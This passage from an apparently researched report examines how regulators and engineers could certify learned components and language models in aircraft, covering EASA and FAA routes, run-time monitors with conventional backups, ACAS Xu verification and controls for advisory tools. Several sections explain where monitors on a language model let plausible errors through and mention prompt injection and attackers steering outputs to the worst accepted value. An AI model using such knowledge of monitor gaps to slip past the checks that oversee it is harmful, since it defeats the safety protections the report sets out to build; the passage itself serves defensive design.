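- **Innocuity:** nothing else in the product does unacceptable harm.

Paul and colleagues write a short argument for each property, with a claim and premises. The manufacturer must support every premise with evidence but may choose how. For intent, the premises cover the requirements and the training data, because the data take the place of the detailed requirements used in ordinary software. For correctness, the manufacturer must verify the network both after training and on the on-board computer. It must also use separate data for development and qualification, so that nobody can tune the network to the final test.

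Innocuity is the hard property to confirm, because nobody can identify an unneeded part of a network and remove it. The researchers therefore ask the manufacturer to list every way the network could cause harm and to counter each one with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. The disagreement alarm in the flight management system is one of those countermeasures. They reason that if every harmful behaviour has a countermeasure, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect.

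The argument depends on the list being complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove. The task is at least manageable for the runway network because it outputs only two numbers, each of which can be right, wrong or missing, and the receiving equipment can limit both. Nobody could draw up a comparable list for a model that can write any sentence.

The researchers had earlier applied the method to a level D example with a minor failure condition. In the harder example, they assume that conventional parts will go through the usual standards, so the new arguments need to cover only the network. This limits how much an authority would have to take on trust, but the method is still at the research stage.

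### A general-purpose language model against the same list

The developer could confirm several items for the narrow task suggested earlier, in which a language model converts an air traffic controller's altitude instruction into a number. The intended function is clear, and its grade in the safety assessment doesn't depend on the technology that performs it. The developer could also confirm faithful implementation and control of changes if the manufacturer runs its own frozen copy of the model.

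A general-purpose model fails outright on data quality, because the manufacturer usually does not know what the training text contained. Even when a supplier publishes its data, nobody selected that text to represent altitude instructions.

Showing that the model generalises requires more data, some of which a manufacturer could collect with effort. Suppose an aircraft receives 20 altitude instructions an hour and any wrong conversion counts as a failure. The limit for a minor failure condition, 10⁻³ failures per hour, then allows one error in 20,000 instructions. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 60,000 consecutive error-free instructions. For a major condition, it takes 6 million. Testing on recordings made after the supplier froze the model would also rule out memorised answers, since the model cannot have seen those recordings in training.

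The operational design domain is harder to define. The manufacturer could specify a language, a set of standard phrases and a range of altitudes, but controllers depart from standard phrases when something unusual happens, which is also when a wrong altitude matters most. Ordinary software could reject every instruction that doesn't match an approved pattern. But if the patterns are strict enough for ordinary software to check, it could probably extract the altitude too, and there would be no reason to use a language model.

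For this kind of model, robustness and security become one problem, because anyone who can send it text can choose the wording. Monitoring it in service would be fairly easy, because pilots read altitude instructions back to the controller and the operator could compare those read-backs with the model's output.

A small model trained on the manufacturer's own labelled recordings would avoid the data problem but would need much the same evidence as the runway network.

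### What the European documents cover

None of the European methods gives a general-purpose language model a finished route into a flight function.

| Document | Coverage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning at EASA levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024, not binding |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds level 3, reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and language models | Proposal, comments closed 12 August 2026 |
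| NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning at levels 1 and 2 | Proposal, published 10 November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Frozen models from supervised learning, up to assurance level C | Draft, target date 31 December 2026 |

A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before changing its regulatory material. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes NPA 2025-07 as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, with three months for comments. It covers supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example, and unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns without those answers. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA left generative AI for a later extension and planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA's September 2026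 paper includes only the first proposal in its list of recent work.

The proposed Issue 03, which EASA calls the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, adds reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give language models as an example of "hybrid AI", which combines learning with symbolic AI, a method that draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. This classification is odd because an ordinary language model is a neural network, but given the classification, a developer shouldn't assume that guidance for neural networks covers language models.

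According to the essay, the draft would cautiously allow off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and a careful evaluation of performance. Ramos Silva and Burke put the ceiling at level D. In effect, EASA would excuse the manufacturer from providing training-data evidence it does not have, but in return would bar the model from functions where that evidence matters most.

The draft also contains a credit for what EASA calls "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on the effects of a system's failure, without counting the accidents it might prevent. According to the essay, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could develop it one assurance level lower. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or lower a system below a set minimum level, and an EASA board would decide each case. A runway-conflict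 warning that would normally need level C might need only level D, if the minimum allowed it.

The credit is reasonable because refusing a useful warning system also leads to deaths, but it is hard to support with evidence. The accidents such a system would prevent are rare, so proving that it prevents more than it causes could take as much data as proving that it is reliable. It is also not clear that the credit would help an off-the-shelf language model. The credit lowers the assurance level but leaves the failure condition unchanged, and according to Ramos Silva and Burke, the draft limits both.

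ED-324 and ARP6983 are the European and American names for one industry standard, which a joint committee has been writing since 2019. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. The first ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives the end of December as the target.

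The standard's first issue would not cover a typical language model, because suppliers usually follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. A developer could argue that the next-token stage is supervised learning, since the text supplies the right answer, but the reinforcement learning would still fall outside the first issue. The cap at level C also excludes the level A runway network. The committee chose these limits to guard against what is new and uncertain in the technology. It left security and human factors to separate documents, so an applicant who met the whole standard would still have to confirm security and the human role by other means.

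### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in many industries, but it applies to aircraft equipment indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the law that gives EASA its powers. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules for AI systems that serve as safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

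A manufacturer of a flight component would therefore meet the Act's requirements through aviation rules and show compliance to the aviation authority. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this part of the Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, starts with the fields that Article 108 names and adds others, such as aerodromes.

After a June vote by the European Parliament (2026), the EU amended the AI Act and the Basic Regulation to simplify how the AI rules take effect. The amending law, *Regulation 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026. NPA 2025-07 predates that law, so an applicant should check any references it makes to the AI Act against the amended version.

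The European route covers a wider set of questions than the FAA's. Waller's slides show an ethics assessment that covers personal data, unfair bias and the risk that people lose skills they no longer practise. The FAA excludes the ethical use of AI from its roadmap and considers bias only where it affects safety. Its example is a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others.

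### The FAA's route through individual projects

The US FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for frozen models. Those rules require a result, such as a system that performs its intended function without unacceptable hazards, but do not prescribe a method. The FAA used the same rules when software was first used in aircraft. It lacks an accepted way to show that a learned component meets them, so it works one out with each applicant.

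The main tool is the issue paper, in which the FAA and an applicant record a certification question and how they will resolve it. An applicant that wants to put a neural network on an aircraft should raise it with the FAA early in development. They agree on the evidence for that project, and the FAA may publish the result as special conditions, which later applicants can consult. When the same question has come up in several projects, the FAA can write general policy.

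This approach keeps the criteria close to real products and avoids fixing a standard before anyone knows which evidence works. However, applicants cannot tell in advance what the FAA will accept, and the FAA itself describes that uncertainty as a barrier. Congress has taken up the wider complaint in the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, which was still under consideration in August 2026, when Inman, Fischer and colleagues described it in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*. The bill text published by the U.S. Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan to improve the issue-paper process, make more use of industry standards and create stable policy where it can.

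In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on AI by the end of that year and to produce position papers on particular uses in early 2026. It gave no date for formal advisory circulars. It estimated that agreed international methods for highly critical frozen models would take three to five years, or until between 2027 and 2029. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. That could mean the AI documents were finished or had not reached the comment stage.

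The FAA wants applicants to begin where failures do the least harm. It uses the term "safety continuum" for the range of risk that society accepts, from scheduled passenger flights, which have the strictest requirements, to experimental aircraft and small drones. On a small drone, level D may be enough even for a system that could cause loss of control. On passenger aircraft, the agency suggests starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects and moving to more critical ones with experience.

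Engineers can use low-risk projects to learn how to define a domain, find bad labels and detect falling performance, and they can discover kinds of failure that nobody had listed. But these projects cannot prove that a critical function is safe. If a network runs for 100,000 hours in a minor function without a failure, that record supports a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and only for that function. An applicant who moves the same network into a level A function has to provide new evidence.

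The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, largely agrees with the FAA. In its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the association asks regulators to begin with low-risk uses and to judge the whole system instead of regulating the model. It also argues that an AI system should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. This is a reasonable safety target, because passengers gain nothing from a rule that treats two equally dangerous failures differently. But the two systems may still need different evidence, because the manufacturer of a neural network has to replace traceability with something else.

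The association also expects current certification to be "largely suitable" for frozen models. The FAA takes a similar view of its rules but considers its software guidance inadequate for learned components. Another FAA-funded report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), is less optimistic. It recommends new standards and certification processes made for AI, along with more research on monitoring systems in real time and on how people work with them. The report came out in June 2026, but its research ended in September 2024, two months after the FAA's roadmap appeared, so it does not cover the proposals EASA has published since.

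## Limiting a learned component with conventional software

If nobody can show that a learned component always behaves safely, its manufacturer can try to keep its mistakes from causing harm. In an approach called run-time assurance, conventional software monitors the component while it runs, and a conventional backup takes over before the aircraft reaches a dangerous state. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this approach to control research from around 2000 that proposed protecting a high-performance controller with a simpler, more trusted one.

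### How the takeover works

The usual reference is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number, F3269. Its drafters had unmanned aircraft in mind but expected parts of it to suit crewed ones. The standard surrounds an untrusted component with four trusted parts, which work like this in each cycle:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data for missing, impossible or inconsistent values.
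2. The learned component proposes a command.
3. A safety monitor checks whether that command, or the aircraft's present motion, is leading out of a safe region.
4. A switch passes on either the proposed command or one from the recovery function, a conventional backup that must have its output ready at that moment.

ASTM defines two boundaries. The outer one is the safety limit, and the arrangement has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The inner one is the threshold at which the monitor switches to the backup. The gap between them has to be wide enough for everything that happens from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

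The monitor can track only the aircraft and ignore the component's commands, so its designers do not need to know anything about the component. The standard's first example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, where the untrusted component is the pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot.

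### The switching condition for a minimum altitude

Suppose a learned component flies an aircraft that must stay above a height h_min. The monitor hands control to the backup when

h − v × t − v² / (2a) − m ≤ h_min

Here h is the current height, v is the rate of descent, and t is the total delay before the backup takes effect. The term v² / (2a) is the recovery height, which is the height the aircraft loses while the backup stops the descent with an upward acceleration a. The margin m covers measurement errors.

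In an invented example, an aircraft flies at 150 metres per second and descends one metre for every five it flies, so its rate of descent, v, is 30 metres per second. The delay is 0.8 seconds, the backup can pull up at 5 metres per second squared, the margin is 20 metres and the floor is 300 metres. The aircraft loses 24 metres during the delay and 90 during the recovery, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at 300 + 24 + 90 + 20 = 434 metres. At twice the rate of descent it would have to switch at 728 metres, mainly because the height lost during the recovery grows with the square of the rate of descent.

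This calculation wrongly assumes that the descent stays steady during the delay, which is an easy mistake for a designer to make. The learned component is still in control for those 0.8 seconds and may push the nose down further. If it adds 5 metres per second squared of downward acceleration, the rate of descent reaches 34 metres per second. The aircraft then loses 25.6 metres during the delay and 115.6 during the recovery. Starting from 434 metres, it descends to about 293, which is below the floor. The correct threshold is 461 metres.

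The monitor has to assume that the learned component will give the worst command it can. The component may stay in control only while the backup can keep the aircraft safe from every state the aircraft could reach before the backup takes effect.

### What the manufacturer has to prove instead

The altitude monitor needs a height, a rate of descent and a few constants, so an engineer can trace every line of its code to a requirement. Nobody has to trace the learned component's weights this way. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and backup still need the assurance level of the function they protect, so a level A function needs a level A monitor and backup.

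The manufacturer also has to show where the protection works. ASTM calls this coverage and defines it as the conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble and some backup can recover from it. If the altitude monitor works at any rate of descent but engineers have proved the pull-up only to 60 metres per second, the aircraft may not use the learned component in faster descents until it has a better backup.

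One advantage of limiting a learned component with conventional software is that the manufacturer could replace the component after approval without repeating most of the certification work. This would help with models whose suppliers keep issuing new versions. However, the manufacturer could avoid that work only if the safety case did not depend on the old version's error rate, and many safety cases would depend on it.

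For example, suppose the learned component gives an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one unsafe command in a million. The rate of unsafe commands that get through is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

which meets the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that both parts read the same altitude sensor. One unsafe command in 100 comes from a false reading, and the monitor, which receives the same false reading, misses one in 100 of those. The overall share of misses is then

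0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁴

or about one in 10,000. The rate becomes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times too high, although the monitor is as good as before in 99 cases out of 100. The backup's failures come on top. If it fails in one takeover in 100,000, the result is 10⁻⁸ per hour even with a perfect monitor.

The figure of one in a million also needs support. The monitor's misses come from failed sensors and from situations that its designers left out. Testers can inject unsafe commands in a simulator instead of waiting for the component to produce them, and three million independent cases without a miss would support the figure with 95% confidence. But these tests can't measure misses in situations that nobody thought to simulate.

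### The ACAS Xu networks

Some learned components are small enough to check mathematically before flight. The best-studied examples are neural networks for an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once per second, the system advises no action or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

ACAS Xu belongs to the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that TCAS uses many if-then rules, and changing one can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict. For the newer family, engineers describe encounters in terms of probabilities and penalties, and a computer scores each possible advisory in each situation.

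The resulting table for ACAS Xu's turns originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, but it still held 600 million numbers and needed more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified computers could take roughly 120 megabytes. Approving new hardware is slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to imitate the table.

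That network was 50 times slower than looking up the table, which mattered because the system may have to handle 30 other aircraft within a second. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. These ran slightly faster than the table. In ten million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was nearly the same, at 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The networks gave fewer alerts than the table but reversed the direction of a turn more often.

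Simulations test only some of the possible cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a proof method that covers some of the rest. Each network in the paper has 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The method turns the network into equations and searches for an input that breaks a stated property. It first tries to solve the equations without deciding which units have positive inputs, and splits the problem into cases only when it gets stuck. If the search ends without finding an input that breaks the property, none exists.

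The researchers tested ten properties:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant, slow intruder, the score for "no action" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "no action" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "no action" (two properties) | Each proved for 42 networks |
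| Consistent advice in a particular region (four properties, one network each) | All proved |
| With large vertical separation, no strong turn | Ran out of time |
| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, only "no action" or another weak left | False |

The researchers judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The last failure was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown, and they planned to retrain the network. Their program used rounded arithmetic, so they did not claim that its proofs were completely sound.

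Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. Researchers still use the same networks to compare tools, and the rules of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allow just under two minutes for each of 186 checks.

All these properties concern a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the two together. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid and worked backwards, second by second, from every state in which the two aircraft are dangerously close. If a chain of states led back to a point outside the system's range, the networks could steer an aircraft from a safe distance into a collision.

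Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Although these assumptions favored the networks, the analysis still found collisions, which also occurred when they ran the original networks without the rounding. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove a rounded version safe. Proved properties are therefore useful evidence about a network, but they can't replace an analysis of the aircraft it steers.

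### Safety nets

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, take a simpler approach that works when the correct answers are already known. They train networks to imitate a table of correct advisories, then run them on every entry in it. Wherever a network gives the wrong advisory, they store that entry and its correct advisory in a small table of exceptions, the safety net. In use, the software checks the exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds no match.

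The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is normally a serious error, but it is legitimate here because the networks only have to memorise a finite list and will never receive an input outside it.

They built safety nets for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
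| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks plus exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The combined system gives the table's advisory for every entry, so a poor network requires a larger safety net but does not make the system less accurate. Both versions would fit on a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

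The guarantee covers only the table's grid points. Real positions fall between them, and the software rounds each one to the nearest point. The table for turns has 41 values for a full circle, about one every 9 degrees, so an intruder can be more than 4 degrees off the direction for which the advisory is correct. Other researchers had earlier proved agreement over whole regions instead of points for their own safety net, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

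The memory savings are also smaller than they appear, because Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the roughly 4 gigabytes that the full ACAS X needs, while their own systems are much smaller. A plain list with one byte for the best advisory at each grid point would take 2.1 MiB for turns and 34.8 MiB for climbs and descents. Each list would be smaller than the corresponding safety net and behave identically. The researchers estimate that tighter storage could cut the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, smaller than the list for climbs and descents.

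Compression matters more for the full system, where Christensen and colleagues estimate 1.2 billion states for each ACAS Xu network. If 40 networks of that size still got 0.35% of their entries wrong, storing the exceptions would take more than 2 gigabytes at the 13 bytes each that they suggest. The full system would need more accurate networks or a more compact way to store the exceptions. They present the work as a demonstration of the method and warn against using its sizes as estimates for a certified product.

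A safety net can be no better than its table because it reproduces the table's advisories exactly, including any dangerous ones. The MCAS software implemented a dangerous requirement in the same way.

### Learned controllers that have flown

Engineers have flown learned controllers on experimental aircraft for two decades. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one in which a neural network learned how the aircraft's flight differed from the designers' model and corrected the commands to the actuators. The network kept learning during flight, and the FAA still treats systems that do this as a research topic. A human safety pilot was the backup.

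Two military programmes have put learned controllers on full-size fighters. In one, the US defence research agency DARPA announced in April 2024 that programs trained by machine learning had chosen and flown the manoeuvres of an X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The X-62A is a research aircraft made to carry experimental control software, and it automatically returns to its normal flight controls if set limits are exceeded. Safety pilots on board could also switch the programs off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

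The Swedish manufacturer Saab reported that Centaur, a program from the company Helsing, controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights in May and June 2025. Centaur flew manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot was on board, and Saab had designed the aircraft to keep its flight-critical software separate from its mission software.

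These controllers were trained for one task, producing manoeuvres from numbers such as positions and speeds, and none of them was a language model.

The flights show that a learned program can manoeuvre a full-size aircraft well while other protections are in place, but they provide very little evidence about failure rates. DARPA counted 21 test flights of the X-62A, during which engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Even 21 one-hour flights with unchanged software and no failures would support only the claim that the software fails less than once every seven hours.

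The protection would not transfer easily to an airliner either. A test pilot watches for trouble throughout a short flight, has trained for that task and sits on an ejection seat. An airline crew has other work to do, and may have seen the system behave correctly for years.

### Putting a monitor around a language model

The arrangement in F3269 could limit a language model's behavior, because it does not depend on knowing how the untrusted component works. Slow output would also matter less, because conventional software would keep flying the aircraft while the model ran, as in the drone experiments.

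Ferrando describes three kinds of check for a language model's output. The simplest looks for forbidden words or patterns, the second tests the meaning against safety rules, and the third is meant to predict violations. Ferrando suggests that a language model could help with the predictions, but insists that the monitor should be built and enforced with formal methods. Otherwise the monitor could share the weaknesses of the model it checks.

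The designers would have to restrict the learned component's output to something a monitor can compare with a limit, such as a target altitude in a fixed format. The monitor could then catch an altitude outside the limit, but not a wrong altitude within it.

| Model's output | Errors a monitor can catch | Errors it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Target altitude | Below the terrain or above the aircraft's ceiling | An altitude the controller gave to another aircraft |
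| Target speed | Too slow to fly or too fast for the structure | A speed that closes the gap to the aircraft ahead |
| Manoeuvre | Too much load on the wings or too steep a bank | A gentle turn in the wrong direction |
| Destination | Out of range or with too short a runway | A suitable airport that nobody asked for |
| Emergency plan | A step that the aircraft's present state forbids | A correct procedure for a different fault |

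A language model is likely to make the errors in the last column, because its wrong answers tend to be plausible. A conventional monitor can compare the output only with the limits and data it has. To catch the wrong destination, it would need the right one from another source, such as the filed flight plan. If that source always has the answer, the aircraft doesn't need the model. But if the model handles changes to the plan, the monitor has nothing to compare them with, so a person has to confirm them.

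Limits on fuel show the same difference. A monitor could divert the aircraft when

F ≤ F_alt + F_res

where F is the remaining fuel, F_alt the fuel needed to reach the nearest suitable airport and F_res the required reserve. This would stop a bad plan from emptying the tanks, but the passengers could still land in the wrong country.

An attacker who can send text to the model may be able to make it repeatedly choose the worst output that the monitor accepts. The designers therefore have to be willing to accept every output inside the safe region, however unlikely it seems in normal use. This condition is reasonable for an altitude between two limits in empty airspace, but very hard to meet for a route through busy airspace.

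### Needless takeovers and missing backups

A cautious monitor can cause accidents. In the altitude example, a larger margin makes it less likely that the aircraft drops below the floor, but more likely that the backup pulls up when nothing is wrong, perhaps into the path of another aircraft. Suppose a needless takeover happens once in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000 of them ends in a catastrophe. Needless takeovers then cause catastrophes at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit, even if the monitor never misses a real danger.

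In the 2008 Qantas accident and the two 737 MAX crashes, conventional software pushed the nose down because of false data. A conventional monitor with the authority to override a learned component could do the same. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between the component and the backup. TCAS has given many needless alerts as traffic has grown, especially near busy airports, and Katz and Moss warn in their review that such alerts can distract pilots and lead them to distrust the system.

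The limits must also change during the flight. A 300-metre floor would prevent every landing, so the monitor needs another safe region for the approach and a trusted way to detect when to use it.

Some functions have no safe backup. In the last seconds before touchdown, for example, the aircraft may be too low to recover. The runway alignment system discussed earlier has a similar problem on the ground, because something else has to steer once a monitor has rejected the network's estimate. If conventional equipment can steer safely in all the same conditions, the manufacturer has to explain what the network adds.

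Small unmanned aircraft have more options because nobody is on board, so the backup can be allowed to destroy the aircraft. In one German project that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a cargo drone flies only over unpopulated land. If it leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach people on the ground.

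## Controlling language models that advise crews, dispatchers and mechanics

An aircraft needs a monitor and a backup when an untrusted component can command it, but most of the language models that aviation companies are now introducing only advise people. They answer mechanics' questions, summarise notices for pilots, or suggest schedules to the dispatchers and planners who run an airline's daily operations. Language-model controls were made for this arrangement, in which a person decides what to do with each output.

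### Tools in use and on trial

At an EASA conference in August 2025, the Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant that uses a language model. EASA (2025) describes the work as part of an Innovation Partnership Contract, under which a company explores a real application with the agency. The contract is not an approval, and EASA did not report that the assistant was in service.

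A similar tool seems to be in daily use. The software company Nagarro describes a "TechOps co-pilot" it built for Germany's largest airline, apparently Lufthansa. Engineers at five airlines type in a fault, the software searches the official manuals, and an OpenAI model drafts an answer. Engineers can pass difficult cases to a specialist. Nagarro does not identify this as the assistant EASA looked at. The company lists "Answer reliability" as "80%" without explaining what the number measures, so it can't be used as an error rate.

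Two other Lufthansa tools are easy to confuse with these. Lufthansa Group's *Research and development*, from its 2025 annual report, describes an AI application that customers use to find recurring faults in logbook entries. According to Computer & Automation's *How legally compliant is AI in maintenance?*, Lufthansa Industry Solutions had outside assessors check its AI Maintenance Assistant against the EU AI Act. Such an assessment concerns legal compliance and does not make the assistant's answers approved maintenance instructions.

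Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* describes the first planned uses. Pilot assistance would need much more proof than documentation, because a pilot in flight may not have time to check the model's output, while someone drafting a document on the ground does.

Jeppesen ForeFlight, whose flight-planning app runs on pilots' tablets and phones, launched ClearNOTAMs in July 2026. It rewrites NOTAMs, the coded notices that warn pilots of things like a closed runway, in plain language. All individual customers could try it free (Jeppesen ForeFlight, *ForeFlight's Newest Feature ClearNOTAMs Brings Clarity to Critical Flight Information*, 2026), and pilots can still open the original notice (Ryan, *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*, 2026). The company has also released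 a connector between ChatGPT and its app for help with flight planning (AIN, *Artificial Intelligence Powers New Jeppesen ForeFlight Features*, 2026). A pilot who loads a route from such a plan into the aircraft should review it like any other generated route.

ForeFlight's radio transcription is not available yet. Zee, a model from the air-taxi developer Archer Aviation, would transcribe controllers' speech on the pilot's iPad so the pilot could check an instruction before reading it back. The model would need no connection in flight, according to AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026). Daleo (2026), in *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile*, reports that the companies have begun the integration and will share more next year. Ryan (2026), in *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions*, still calls it "proposed". The text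 is a useful second source as long as the pilot also listens. A pilot who reads back from the screen alone has nothing to check the text against, and the model can transcribe "one five thousand" as "one six thousand" without any sign that the text may be wrong.

The FAA is testing a simpler solution for departure clearances. Its Mobile Clearance service lets pilots request a clearance through the ForeFlight or Garmin app and moves it to a digital format. No model has to recognise speech if the clearance starts out as text. The FAA began the evaluation in Houston in May and later added airports in Wisconsin and Kansas (FAA, 2026).

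ForeFlight's airline agents are part of Airflow, which Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) introduced in July as its "aviation intelligence engine". The first three agents help crews trade trips, help planners build schedules, and compare possible responses when an aircraft or crew is unavailable. They give recommendations with reasons, and staff decide whether to act on them. Ryan (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, reports that the company is looking for airlines to join a development phase and expects a broader rollout early in 2027. These agents are far removed from flight control, but their recommendations account for crew fatigue, so a bad schedule could still affect safety.

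*Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight* (Daleo, 2026) reports that customers can also adjust how much human oversight the agents get. If any setting lets an agent carry out its own recommendation, an airline could turn an advisory function into an authoritative one without changing the model. The assessor therefore has to classify the most automatic setting the airline can select.

FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is the only one of these tools designed specifically for decisions in the cockpit. It is named after a routine many crews learn: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The software organises information, compares options and highlights uncertainties. Kairós says, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition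 at EASA's September 2026 conference. Conference attendees voted on the medals, which does not replace certification, and Ryan reports no use on actual flights.

### Nine controls in three settings

The table compares how the usual language-model controls apply to a conventional control law, a model that advises a person, and a model whose output reaches an aircraft system. Prompt injection, in the first row, means planting instructions in text that the model will read.

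| Control | Conventional control law | Model that advises | Model whose output reaches an aircraft system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection defence | Nothing to act on | Admits only trusted documents and limits what the model can open or change | The same, plus strict limits on every command |
| Grounding in approved documents | Nothing to act on | Gives the model the relevant pages | Helps only if a document contains the answer |
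| Source citation | Nothing to act on | Lets the reader open the page | No reader, but software can compare a value with its source |
| Refusal when unsure | Related: a channel stops when results disagree | Sends the question to a specialist | Safe only if a backup exists |
| Output-format check | Related: range and rate limits | Confirms that cited pages and part numbers exist | Essential, but passes plausible errors |
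| Adversarial testing | Related: tests with abnormal inputs | Misleading questions and planted instructions | The same, on the whole system in a simulator |
| Version control | Exists already | Covers the model, its instructions, the search index and the manuals | The same, and a change may need new approval |
| Logging | Exists already | Question, pages, answer and action taken | The same, matched to flight data |
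| Human review | Nothing to act on in flight | The main protection | Too late once the output takes effect |

Four of the nine controls cannot be applied to a running control law, for the reasons given earlier. A proposal to add a prompt filter to such a law should make an assessor question whether its writer understands what the system contains.

Aviation has long used version control and logging. DO-178C requires developers to identify every version of the requirements, code and tests and to control each change, and airliners carry flight data recorders. Conventional aircraft software is also subject to security rules, under the separate standards mentioned earlier. Language models add more items to control, because changing a model's instructions or rebuilding its search index can alter its answers as much as replacing the model can.

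The last column describes weaker protection than the one before it, even where the control is the same. For example, the Lufthansa Group describes an idea from a ChatGPT hackathon for using a language model to turn NOTAMs into a machine-readable format. ClearNOTAMs does a similar job, but its output goes to a pilot who can open the original notice, whereas machine-readable output goes to other software. If the model changed a closure of runway 09L to a closure of 09R, a format check would pass it because both runways exist. Ordinary software could catch this mistake by searching the original notice for "09R", but a mistake about the hours of the closure would be much harder to catch.

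One control missing from most lists is to have the model call a deterministic tool. AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) quotes Matt Liotta of the charter company FlyExclusive, who advises against using AI for anything that needs determinism but adds that a model can call such a tool and work with the result. A maintenance assistant could use the model to understand the question and then have ordinary software copy the torque value from the manual's table. This would prevent the model from inventing the number, though it might still pick the wrong row.

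### A maintenance question from start to signature

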